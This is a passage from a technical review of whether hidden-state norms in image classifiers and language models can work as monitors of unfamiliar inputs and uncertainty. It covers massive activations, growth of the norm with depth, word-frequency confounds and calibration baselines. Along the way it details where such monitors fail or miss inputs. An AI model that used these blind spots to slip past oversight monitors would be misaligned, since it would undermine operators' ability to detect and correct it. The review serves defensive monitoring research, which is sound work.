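|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| original | 81.8% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| miil | 84.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% |

Augreg2 is slightly more accurate than augreg, but the detector missed twice as many unfamiliar images when it used augreg2's original features. A team that tuned a monitor on one version and then deployed the other could not predict this difference from the accuracy figures.

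The last column shows the remedy Müller and Hein propose in *Mahalanobis++*. They divide every feature vector by its norm before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance, so that only direction counts. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.5 to 34.9 percent. On NINCO alone, the share fell from 53.8 to 42.9 percent. The largest drop, from 95.5 to 44.5 percent, was in a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Rescaling made detection worse in three models, two of which used the augreg recipe.

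Rescaling also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At the usual threshold, the detector wrongly rejects 5 percent of familiar test images. In SwinV2-B, the rejected images came from 634 of the thousand classes before rescaling and from 728 afterwards. A deployed monitor with uneven false alarms would repeatedly interrupt work on some kinds of input and almost never on others.

These results show that the norm distorts a distance that includes it. They don't rule out that a separate score could use the norm to help detect unfamiliar inputs.

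### Long vectors far from the training data

Theory gives another reason to distrust long vectors. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of its answer when an input is scaled up far enough. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If $x$ is an input and $\alpha$ a growing multiplier, $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

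$$v_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(u_k\cdot x) + a_k,$$

where the vector $u_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change, so the gaps between logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$. If the gap between two classes grows by 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$, then, ignoring the constants, the favoured class has a probability of 0.73 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same $u_k$ in such a region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

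The feature norm has to grow as well, because the classification layer is a fixed linear map and can produce ever larger gaps only from ever longer feature vectors. A monitor that flags short vectors would therefore rate the most remote inputs as the most familiar. The Mahalanobis distance grows with length, so it would flag these inputs, but it misses blank pictures, which the norm monitor would catch.

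Dividing all logits by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but Hein and colleagues point out that confidence still approaches 1 as the input grows. They contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose units respond less the farther an input is from stored training examples. Far from the data, all their logits approach zero, so every class gets about the same probability.

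Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem is more relevant to data without a natural maximum, such as some sensor readings. It doesn't cover vision transformers or language models, because their normalisation layers are not piecewise linear.

Hein and colleagues proposed changing the training instead. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises any confident answer on them. The method also searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trains on that. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data, which prevents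 extreme confidence in any of them. The proof doesn't limit the length of the features, so a norm-based monitor would still need a separate fix.

### Training that frees the norm

The evidence so far concerns classifiers trained without regard to the norm. Two groups have shown that a small change in training can make the norm much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, at least on small images.

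In *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) argue that the norm holds little information about individual images after ordinary training, because training pushes all the feature vectors towards the same length. They base this on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in ordinary training. The feature vectors of each class converge on their class mean, and the class means become equally long and equally far apart. Cross-entropy reaches its theoretical minimum only in this arrangement. Haas and colleagues also found that norms became more uniform over the course of ordinary training.

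This explanation is incomplete, since unfamiliar images could still have shorter vectors even if familiar images all had vectors of equal length. It does fit their observation that, after ordinary training, familiar images have longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, but not by enough for a competitive detector.

To fix this, they rescale each feature vector to length 1 before the classification layer during training, and record its original length. When the model is in use, that length is the novelty score. The change takes two lines of code.

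During such training, the length of the original vector $z$ has no effect on the loss $L$. Multiplying $z$ by any positive constant leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along $z$:

$$\left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial z},\, z \right\rangle = 0.$$

A step along the gradient is therefore at right angles to the vector and, by Pythagoras' theorem, makes it longer. A vector of length 5 that moves 1 unit sideways has a new length of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. The more training adjusts an image's features, the longer its vector should become. Haas and colleagues combine this with an existing theory that weight updates mostly fit patterns shared by many images. The norm would then measure how much of an image consists of common training patterns.

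Training moves the features by changing weights that all images share, so it can't move each vector freely, contrary to the argument's assumption. Weight decay also counteracts the growth. But when Haas and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 test images into four groups by final norm, the features with the largest norms had changed most during training, which is consistent with the argument. The norms also became more varied during this training, whereas ordinary training had made them more uniform.

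In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 passes through the data, the recorded norm separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.974. The AUROC was lower, at 0.887, for CIFAR-100, whose pictures are much more similar to CIFAR-10's. FeatureNorm, a score that uses an earlier block of an ordinarily trained network, did very slightly better on the house numbers (0.978) but much worse on CIFAR-100 (0.745). Haas and colleagues caution that the link between norm and familiarity may not hold for every model or dataset, and that batch size and uneven class sizes could weaken it.

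*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) had earlier found a similar result. It trained networks to match the direction of an output vector to that of a word vector for the right label, so length again had no effect on the loss. The output vectors were shorter both for unfamiliar images and for images the networks misclassified, so under this kind of training the norm may help detect errors as well as unfamiliar inputs.

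### T2FNorm

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) independently developed nearly the same method in *T2FNorm*. They also rescale the features during training, but to length 10 instead of 1. To score an image for novelty, they skip the rescaling, multiply the original features by 10 and compute the output confidence. The norm affects this confidence, and therefore the score, because a shorter vector produces smaller gaps between logits.

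They measured the effect on norms in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm, an earlier method, rescales the logits instead of the features.

| Training method | Mean norm, familiar images | Mean norm, unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

For example, suppose a vector of length 10 gives the top class a lead of 5 over its only rival. A typical familiar image has a norm of 0.90, which is multiplied by 10 to give a length of 9. The lead is then 4.5 and the confidence is 0.99. A typical unfamiliar image whose vector points in the same direction has a length of 1.5 after multiplication, so the lead is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.68.

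With ordinary training, a detector based on output confidence accepted 53.4 percent of unfamiliar images as familiar, averaged over nine collections. With T2FNorm, the share fell to 19.7 percent, and classification accuracy hardly changed. When Regmi and colleagues left the rescaling on during scoring, the share rose to 48.7 percent, so most of the benefit depends on scoring with the original length.

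With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the improvement was much smaller, from 78.9 to 68.2 percent. Regmi and colleagues tested only on the small images in the two CIFAR datasets, and they say the results may not carry over to larger images or real-world use.

The two groups explain the method differently. Regmi and colleagues suggest that the network learns to place familiar images near a sphere of fixed radius, and that unfamiliar images lack the features that would place them there. But the loss does not depend on a vector's original length, so it cannot by itself explain why familiar images ended up near length 1. Haas and colleagues' account predicts that the vectors grow during training, but T2FNorm's vectors are shorter than those from ordinary training. Weight decay, which Regmi and colleagues used, could reconcile the two results if it shrinks all the vectors while training updates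 keep lengthening the familiar ones, but neither group tested this.

Findings also conflict on whether tightly clustered classes help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that adding a loss that pulls each class's features closer together makes detection worse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two forms of feature collapse as weaknesses of LogitNorm. A comparison of 80 ImageNet classifiers, described below, found better detection where classes were tighter. The studies used different detectors, which may explain the conflict.

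### Separating length from direction

The methods that discard the norm and the methods that rely on it both treat length and direction as separate quantities. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) tested whether this separation helps, using a more flexible detector.

A normalising flow is a network that transforms data reversibly into a standard Gaussian distribution. Because the transformation $g$ is reversible, it gives an exact probability density for any feature vector $z$:

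$$p(z) = q(g(z))\,\left|\det\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|,$$

where $q$ is the Gaussian density and the determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space. The detector flags vectors with low density. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't assume that each class is Gaussian, and it needs no labels.

For each classifier, Cook and colleagues trained one flow on the original features and another on the features rescaled to length 1. The table shows the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

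| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Original features | Features rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.856 | 0.965 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.577 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | textures | 0.870 | 0.982 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | plants and animals | 0.498 | 0.818 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | textures | 0.879 | 0.929 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | scenes (Places) | 0.796 | 0.770 |

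With the original features, a clear picture of a cat could have a low density just because its vector was unusually long. Rescaling the vectors removes such false alarms. It helped greatly in both ResNets but much less in Swin-T, a vision transformer, where it slightly reduced performance on two scene collections.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the flow trained on rescaled features showed that images with more typical directions tended to have larger norms and that the classifier was more often right about them. The flow trained on the original features showed neither pattern. The norm therefore carries information about familiarity in this classifier, but a density that mixes norm with direction hides it. In ResNet-50, the improved detector still did worse than plain output confidence on images of plants and animals and on both scene collections.

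Other detectors measure direction and norm separately and add the results. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) measures how well an image's direction matches the predicted class and adds a term for the norm. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) compares rescaled features with their nearest neighbours in the training data. It recovers some of the information about size lost in rescaling from the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. The combination did better than the nearest-neighbour score alone in most of the paper's tests.

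### What an operator can find out

The best evidence that the norm can track how unfamiliar an input is comes from models trained on small images with a loss that ignores the norm. In these models, the monitor has to measure the norm before the activations are rescaled. After ordinary training, the difference in norm between familiar and unfamiliar images can be small, and in large pretrained classifiers it can reverse.

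Most organisations that deploy a model did not train it, and the facts they usually have about it are little help in predicting whether its norms will detect unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy is a poor guide. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, Cook and colleagues found that how tightly a model's classes cluster correlated with how well their flow detected textures (0.72), but almost not at all with accuracy (−0.02). The name of the architecture doesn't help either, as augreg and augreg2 show. Even a full description of the training might not be enough, because Müller and Hein could not say why the augreg recipe produces such regular norms.

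An operator who can read the hidden features can test the norm directly, but the easiest test, using blank or noisy pictures, is misleading. Such pictures tend to have short feature vectors even in models where unknown objects have long ones, so a monitor could pass this test and still fail in use. Recording norms on familiar data shows how much they vary and whether false alarms would concentrate on certain classes, but not whether unfamiliar inputs have norms above or below that range. To learn that, the operator needs realistic examples of the unfamiliar inputs the system might receive. The operator would have to repeat the test after every update, since a change in the final round of training can alter the norms. An operator who receives only the model's outputs cannot run any of these tests.

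Large language models normalise the final hidden state before computing the logits, so they partly meet the condition that Haas and Regmi created on purpose. But the models' norms also change for many reasons unrelated to novelty.

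## What else changes the norm in a language model

The second premise is that changes in a language model's norms are not mostly due to irrelevant causes. Three such causes are layer depth, a few tokens with extreme values, and word frequency. The norm typically grows several-fold from early to late layers, and one token can have a norm hundreds of times that of its neighbours. Differences between prompts are much smaller. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that the norm's standard deviation across similar prompts was 2 to 4 percent of its mean.

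### Growth with depth

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, so it is almost five times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5.

The norm grows at different rates in other models. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recorded the residual stream of three models at the equals sign that ends an arithmetic prompt. The last column shows the average growth rate calculated from their figures.

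| Model | Layers compared | Growth in mean norm | Average growth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 4 to 24 of 28 | 3.1 times | 5.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 3.7 times | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 8.8 times | 9.5% |

An average growth rate can hide large differences between layers. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found that the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers they analysed. They also measured growth per layer of 11, 8 and 33 percent, respectively. The 33 percent figure comes from layer 18 of Qwen's 36 layers. If every layer of that model grew as fast, the norm would increase more than 25,000-fold.

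Part of the growth follows from simple geometry. When a layer adds an update $u$ to the stream $h$, the new length is given by

$$\|h+u\|_2^2 = \|h\|_2^2 + 2\,h\cdot u + \|u\|_2^2.$$

Adding an update to the residual stream makes the stream longer unless the update points far enough against it. For example, an update of length 3 at right angles to a stream of length 10 produces a stream of length about 10.4. An update in the same direction as the stream needs a length of only about 0.4 to do the same. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) argues that updates in a high-dimensional space are unlikely to keep pointing against the stream, so addition alone tends to lengthen it.

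But addition alone would not produce steady percentage growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) considers a stream made of independent random updates of length 1. After $L$ updates, its expected squared length is $L$, so its norm is about $\sqrt{L}$. The second update would lengthen the stream by 41 percent and the 48th by only 1 percent. A late layer has to write an update comparable in length to the stream to have much effect on it. Franke and colleagues argue that later layers therefore learn to produce larger outputs, which makes the stream grow faster.

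GPT-2 XL fits this account. Its attention and feed-forward outputs grow with depth at about the same rate as the residual stream. In layers 30 to 43, the feed-forward outputs grow at that rate even when the inputs are random vectors of fixed length, so at least some of the growth comes from the weights rather than the text.

The norm may also grow because growth helps clear out old information. To delete something from the stream, a layer would have to write its exact opposite, which is difficult because normalisation removes the stream's length from the layer's input. Writing new information at a larger scale is easier and makes the old information relatively smaller. With growth of 4.5 percent per layer, the relative size of an old component halves in about 16 layers. This explanation remains a hypothesis, and the norm falls near the end of some models, so layers must be able to cancel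 old information to some extent.

The explanations differ on whether late layers' updates are large enough as the norm grows. Figliolia and Millidge stress that weight decay penalises the large weights a late layer would need, which leaves its updates too weak. Franke and colleagues suggest that the learned gains in the normalisation steps supply the needed scale. Both groups also built models that limit or remove the norm's growth, and these trained at least as well as standard models. In some of Figliolia and Millidge's comparisons, the standard model's norm was up to 120 times larger. A large norm in a late layer is therefore mostly a product of the architecture, and language modelling does not require it.

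A monitor can remove the average effect of depth by comparing each norm only with others from the same layer. Without this step, averages over layers are weighted toward the late ones. If the norm grew by 4.5 percent at every layer of a 48-layer model, the last twelve layers would contribute 47 percent of the total.

Thresholds also don't carry over between models. Kumar and colleagues compared three models whose hidden states all have 4,096 entries, yet at each layer they measured, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 5 to 20 times those in Llama.

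### Massive activations

A hidden state has a massive activation when a few of its entries are extremely large. A common definition requires an entry to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median entry in the layer, although small models show the same pattern at lower values. These entries determine almost all of the norm.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise. In Llama 2 7B they come from the feed-forward network of the second layer, where a few output entries follow approximately

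$$\text{output} \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot \tilde h)^2.$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is an unusually large constant. Squaring exaggerates differences between tokens. If the projection $s\cdot\tilde h$ is 54 for one token and 3 for another, the first token's output is 324 times as large. The affected entries share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

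The outliers then persist in the residual stream, because updates from the middle layers to the same entries are usually a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more layers cancel the outliers by writing values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in layer 31 of 32. In Qwen3 8B, the outliers appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two of its 36 layers. A monitor that reads the middle layers will therefore record the outliers, which are mostly gone from the final state.

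The first token of a prompt nearly always has a massive activation, whatever the token is. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the start of the input and found that at least 98 percent of them produced a massive activation in each of seven models. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 out of 32,000 did. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This moves its hidden state towards the direction that the feed-forward network amplifies. Full stops and newlines can also have massive activations, because they attend mainly to themselves in many early-layer attention heads.

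Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the first token's norm in Qwen3-4B jumped in a single layer to hundreds or thousands of times that of other tokens. It then stayed stable through the middle layers and was similar for inputs from different tasks. The first token's vector therefore carries almost no information about the prompt's content.

### Why the outliers exist and what sets their size

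Massive activations often occur with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention despite having little relevant content. Each head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. Normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical vectors, which gives the heads a stable default target.

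Sun and colleagues showed that models can have attention sinks without extreme activation values. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and then repeated the training with one change at a time.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 1,848 |
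| Extra normalisation of each component's output | 9.8 | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function applied to each entry | 10.0 | 153 |

The extra normalisation hardly changed how common sinks were, and replacing normalisation made them more common. The largest activation varied by a factor of 80 between models of similar quality, so its size is a poor indicator of how well a model predicts text.

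McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* how training sets this size. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their training gradients accumulate there. Normalisation divides the gradient by the scale of the hidden state, so a longer vector reduces the accumulated gradient. When the researchers removed large entries one at a time, the gradient changed roughly in inverse proportion to the remaining scale, as this explanation predicts. Weight decay counteracts the growth. The peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak.

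The affected entries also differ between training runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds, and no two shared any of their three largest entries. The position of the sink token could also change. Within a run, the largest entries were set early and stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text. An operator can therefore find the affected entries once for a given model, but can't reuse a list from another model.

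### One token in an average

Suppose the first token in a 100-token prompt has a norm of 20,000 and the other 99 each have a norm of 100. The average norm is then 299. If the norms of those 99 tokens all rose by 20 percent, the average would rise by less than 7 percent.

The average also depends heavily on prompt length. With 20 tokens and the same norms, it would be 1,095. A monitor that used this average would mostly measure how short the prompt was.

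Leaving out the first token removes most of the distortion in the average norm, and averaging only over the response excludes that token automatically. Full stops and newlines need a separate check because they can occur anywhere, including in the response. Using the median instead of the mean is another option, but it would also hide a single unusual token that the monitor was meant to catch.

An operator could instead remove the affected entries before computing the norm, which keeps the token in the data and may recover variation that the large entries hid. Suppose one entry is 3,000 and the rest of the vector has a length of 100. If the length of the rest increases to 120, the full norm rises by only 0.02 percent, but the norm without the large entry rises by 20 percent. The recovered variation may not be useful, however, since no context precedes the first token.

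### How much norms vary between prompts

Apart from the effects of depth and outliers, the norm also varies from one input to the next. Guda measured this variation in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using 40 prompts per model designed to have simple one-token answers. Averaged over the layers, the standard deviation of the norm ranged from 2.3 percent of the mean in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3.6 percent in Gemma 2B.

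High-dimensional geometry predicts a narrow range. For a random vector with $d$ independent entries of equal variance, the standard deviation of the norm is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

of its mean, or 1.1 percent for 4,096 entries. The three models of that width had values of 2.5 to 3.2 percent. Real hidden states therefore varied more than this idealised case, but still only slightly.

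A narrow range could help a monitor detect unfamiliar inputs. If the standard deviation is 3 percent of the mean norm, an input that shortens the vector to 10 percent below the mean would be more than three standard deviations away. But Guda's measurement doesn't show whether unfamiliar inputs have this effect. Forty similar prompts are also too few to show how often ordinary inputs would produce extreme norms and cause false alarms.

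A large constant component could also make the range look narrower than it is. Suppose one part of the hidden state has a length of 90 for every prompt, and a second part, at right angles to it, has a length of 40. Lengthening the second part by 10 percent raises the total norm by less than 2 percent, from 98.5 to 100.2. Guda makes a similar point about massive activations, which can dominate the norm while contributing little to its variation.

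Guda's range is narrow, whereas Gupta and colleagues found wide variation between tokens within a layer. They looked at running text, with different words in different positions, while Guda compared short prompts of the same kind, so much of the wider variation may come from the tokens themselves.

Guda also tested whether length affects what a model predicts. One experiment changed the part of the hidden state outside the predicted token's direction and the directions in which prompts differ most. This part covers more than 99 percent of the dimensions. Across ten instruction-tuned models, halving this part's length at an early layer changed the next-token probabilities by 0.047 nats, a unit of difference between probability distributions. Shuffling its entries and flipping some of their signs changed the probabilities by 2.846 nats, about 60 times as much.

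Normalisation partly explains this difference, because it compensates for changes in length but not in direction. The norm can therefore change a lot without making the model's predictions much worse. As a result, training puts little pressure on the norm to track any particular property of the input, although the two may still be correlated.

### Rare and common words

Word frequency is likely to cause false alarms because rare words appear in ordinary text. The best evidence on word frequency concerns a hidden state's distance from the centre of the data rather than its norm.

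In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three older language models with 12 layers each. They collected hidden states from 1,000 sentences of the British National Corpus and fitted a Gaussian to them at each layer. They then scored each token in 5,000 other sentences by how improbable its hidden state was under that layer's Gaussian. The score rises with the hidden state's Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's centre.

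In the lower layers, common tokens were close to the centre and rare tokens were far from it. The correlation between the score and word frequency weakened in the upper layers. It disappeared in XLNet, but a small one remained in the other two models. Rare tokens also occupied a different region of the space. In plots of RoBERTa's hidden states, the rarest fifth of tokens was separate from the rest at layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, even though the correlation was weaker in the later layers.

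The pattern arises because most of the hidden states used to fit the distribution come from common tokens, so its centre lies near them. Li and colleagues could not explain why the effect weakens with depth.

None of this determines whether rare tokens have longer or shorter vectors. Suppose the centre is at (10, 0), one rare token is at (4, 0) and another is at (16, 0). Both are 6 units from the centre, but their norms are 4 and 16. In general, if $\mu$ is the centre,

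$$\|h\|_2^2 = \|h-\mu\|_2^2 + 2\,\mu\cdot(h-\mu) + \|\mu\|_2^2,$$

and the middle term can have either sign. A token far from the centre can therefore have a large, small or average norm.

Frequent tokens can have very long vectors, because massive activations can occur on full stops and newlines, which are among the most common tokens in any text. A rule that treats long vectors as a sign of rare words would fail on these tokens. An operator has to measure how the norm changes with token frequency at each layer of the deployed model, leaving out massive activations so that they don't determine the result.

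Li and colleagues also tested whether distance could detect sentences that were strange for reasons other than rare words. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors such as "the boy eat the sandwich" generally raised the distance starting at layer 3 or 4. Errors of meaning, such as a house eating a sandwich, generally raised it only from about layer 9. Implausible statements did not raise it at any layer. On 120 sentence pairs that contrasted a typical event with an unlikely one, such as prosecutors accusing defendants and prosecutors accusing sheriffs, the distance identified the odd sentence 48.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. RoBERTa's word probabilities identified it 93.9 percent of the time.

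This result is discouraging for oversight because implausible claims are closer to what a reviewer cares about than rare words or bad grammar. The output contained information about implausibility that the distance did not capture. A measure of unusual hidden states can therefore respond to the form of a sentence and miss an implausible meaning. The result concerns distance in older models, so it does not rule out a useful norm in newer ones.

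### Under-trained tokens

A token's vector can directly reveal a lack of training in one case. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and these embeddings start as small random values. A token that almost never occurs in the training text receives few updates, so its embedding stays close to its initial value.

Sun and colleagues found that all but a few vocabulary items produced a massive activation at the start of a prompt. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings were close to the initial values, probably because training had seldom updated them. There were 113 exceptions in Llama 2 7B and 2,477 in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose vocabulary is almost five times as large.

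An under-trained embedding that is still near its initial value should have a norm near its initial norm. It will stand out if training has moved most other embeddings to a different length. It may be shorter or longer than the others, depending on how the developers initialised and trained the model. The norm is only a first filter, because a well-trained embedding can happen to have the same length.

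Embeddings are fixed after training, so an operator can do this check once, without a runtime monitor, by examining the whole vocabulary and listing suspect tokens. Software can then look for these tokens in the input without access to hidden states. The signal is harder to isolate in later layers, where the hidden state also contains information from other tokens.

Under-trained tokens can also mislead a monitor that relies on the averages described above. If a single under-trained token comes first and produces no massive activation, the average norm of the 100-token prompt would fall from 299 to about 100.

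Poorly trained token embeddings also don't account for most of what a model doesn't know. A question about an obscure politician's birthday may contain only common tokens with well-trained embeddings. The model lacks knowledge about the combination of those tokens, which cannot be detected from the embedding norms.

### Correcting for layer, position and token

An operator can reduce the effect of irrelevant causes by comparing each norm with an appropriate baseline. The simplest version uses text from normal operation to calculate the mean and standard deviation at each layer. A more precise version does this separately for each token. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the corrected score is

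$$z = \frac{\|h\|_2 - m_{\ell,t}}{s_{\ell,t}},$$

where $m_{\ell,t}$ is the usual norm of that token at that layer and $s_{\ell,t}$ is its standard deviation.

Suppose a token has a norm of 112 in a layer where the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 5. Its norm is 2.4 standard deviations above the layer mean, so a monitor with a threshold of 2 would flag it. But if this token's norm averages 110 with a standard deviation of 2, its corrected score is only 1, and the monitor would not flag it.

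Correcting for the token can also reveal unusual norms that are missed when comparing with the layer average. A norm of 99 looks ordinary in the same layer, but it is 3.5 deviations high for a token with a usual norm of 92 and a deviation of 2.

Norms need a separate correction for position, mainly for the first token. The first token's norm is so stable that even a tiny change could produce a high standardised score, so leaving it out is safer than standardising it. A full stop may have a massive activation in one place and not in another, so its norms form two clusters, and a single mean would fall between them without representing either.

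Per-token baselines need a lot of data. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 32 layers, which makes about 4.1 million combinations of token and layer. A token that occurs once per million words would appear about ten times in a calibration set of ten million words. With ten independent observations from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 24 percent. The operator could pool tokens of similar frequency, but this brings back some of the differences between tokens that the correction was meant to remove.

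The shortage is worst in text from unfamiliar fields, where the monitor matters most, because such text often contains rare tokens. Correcting for token rarity can also remove part of the signal. If a chemistry question is unusual mainly because it is full of rare compound names, and the activations for each name have their usual norm, the corrected scores will all look ordinary. A norm that mostly reflects word frequency adds little to a simple frequency table, since an operator can detect rare words by counting them in the input.

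The calibration text also matters. Li and colleagues identified the ungrammatical sentence in 79.7 percent of pairs when they fitted their Gaussian distribution to academic writing, and in 84.0 percent when they fitted it to fiction. They suggest that the vocabulary and grammar of fiction may be closer to those of the test sentences. A norm baseline from one kind of text could likewise be inaccurate for another.

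A table of typical norms for each layer, position and token cannot remove the effects of context. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each hidden state, so the same word may produce a different norm in computer code than in a letter, or in one benchmark than in another. An operator could add separate baselines for language, task and prompt length, but each division leaves less data per baseline. A sufficiently narrow baseline would also compare an unfamiliar input only with others like it, so the input would no longer look unfamiliar.

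The operator can check the correction on two sets of text not used in the calibration. On ordinary traffic, the flags should not cluster on particular words, languages or prompt lengths. On realistic unfamiliar inputs, the corrected norm should still fall outside its usual range, and by more than a word count alone would predict. If the monitor passes the first check but fails the second, the correction has removed the signal as well as the false alarms.

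Some of the remaining variation may be useful. Certain neurons in the final layer increase the norm of the residual stream, which flattens the output probabilities, so the norm may be directly linked to uncertainty about the next token. Others shift the prediction towards common or rare tokens.

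## How the final-layer norm relates to next-token uncertainty

The third premise is that the norm tracks the model's uncertainty. The final hidden state is the best place to test this, because only one normalisation step and the unembedding matrix separate it from the next-token probabilities. Scaling up the whole vector has almost no effect on those probabilities, but lengthening it only in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output makes the model less certain.

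### Same length, different confidence

Suppose a model's hidden state has four coordinates and its vocabulary has two tokens. The RMSNorm gains are all 1, the first token's logit is the first normalised coordinate, and the second token's logit is always 0. For the state (4, 0, 2, 0), the root mean square of the entries is 2.24, so the first token's logit is 4/2.24 = 1.79 and its probability is 0.86.

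| Final state | Norm | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 2, 0) | 4.47 | 0.86 |
| (8, 0, 4, 0) | 8.94 | 0.86 |
| (2, 0, 4, 0) | 4.47 | 0.71 |

Doubling the state leaves the probability at 0.86. In a real model, RMSNorm adds a tiny constant before dividing, so the probability changes slightly, but the change is negligible for vectors of ordinary length. The state (2, 0, 4, 0) has the same norm as (4, 0, 2, 0) but gives the first token a probability of only 0.71, because its first coordinate is smaller. A monitor that recorded only the norm could not distinguish these two states.

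### Why the classifier mechanism does not transfer

In an ordinary image classifier, cross-entropy rewards longer feature vectors on images the classifier gets right. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference*, prove that a final normalisation step removes this reward, because the gradient then has no component along the final state, as in Haas and colleagues' rescaled image classifiers. Without the final normalisation, whenever the correct token has the highest logit,

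$$\nabla_h L\cdot h \le -(1-p)\,m,$$

where $h$ is the final state, $L$ the loss, $p$ the probability of the correct token and $m$ its lead over the nearest rival. With a lead of 2 and a probability of 0.88, the bound is −0.24, so making the vector 1 percent longer would lower the loss by at least about 0.0024.

Kanavalau and colleagues tested this on language models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. When they phased out the final normalisation during training, the logits grew rapidly. Adding a penalty for deviating from a fixed norm strongly suppressed this growth. So the mechanism that lengthens the vectors of familiar images would also operate in a language model if the final normalisation did not block it.

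Without that incentive, training controls the final norm only loosely. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) reports an extreme case in looped language models, which pass the hidden state through the same stack of layers several times. The models ran four loops, with a loss after each. When the smaller model (44 million parameters) normalised its state before the unembedding, the final norm averaged 39,207, with a standard deviation of 19,891 across three training runs. Without that normalisation, the norm averaged 44.

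Sharma and Vu also rescaled every hidden state to the length it had after the first loop. In the models with normalised outputs, this cut the final norms by 45 to 60 percent and raised the loss by only about 0.0005. Norms probably drift less in ordinary transformers, because those models don't feed the final state back into the same layers.

The norm of a hidden state can reflect how familiar an input is even when the training loss doesn't depend on it, as Haas and colleagues showed with classifiers. But in language models, some final-layer neurons adjust confidence by changing the norm of the final hidden state. A large norm could therefore come from this adjustment even when the input is familiar.

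### How entropy neurons flatten the distribution

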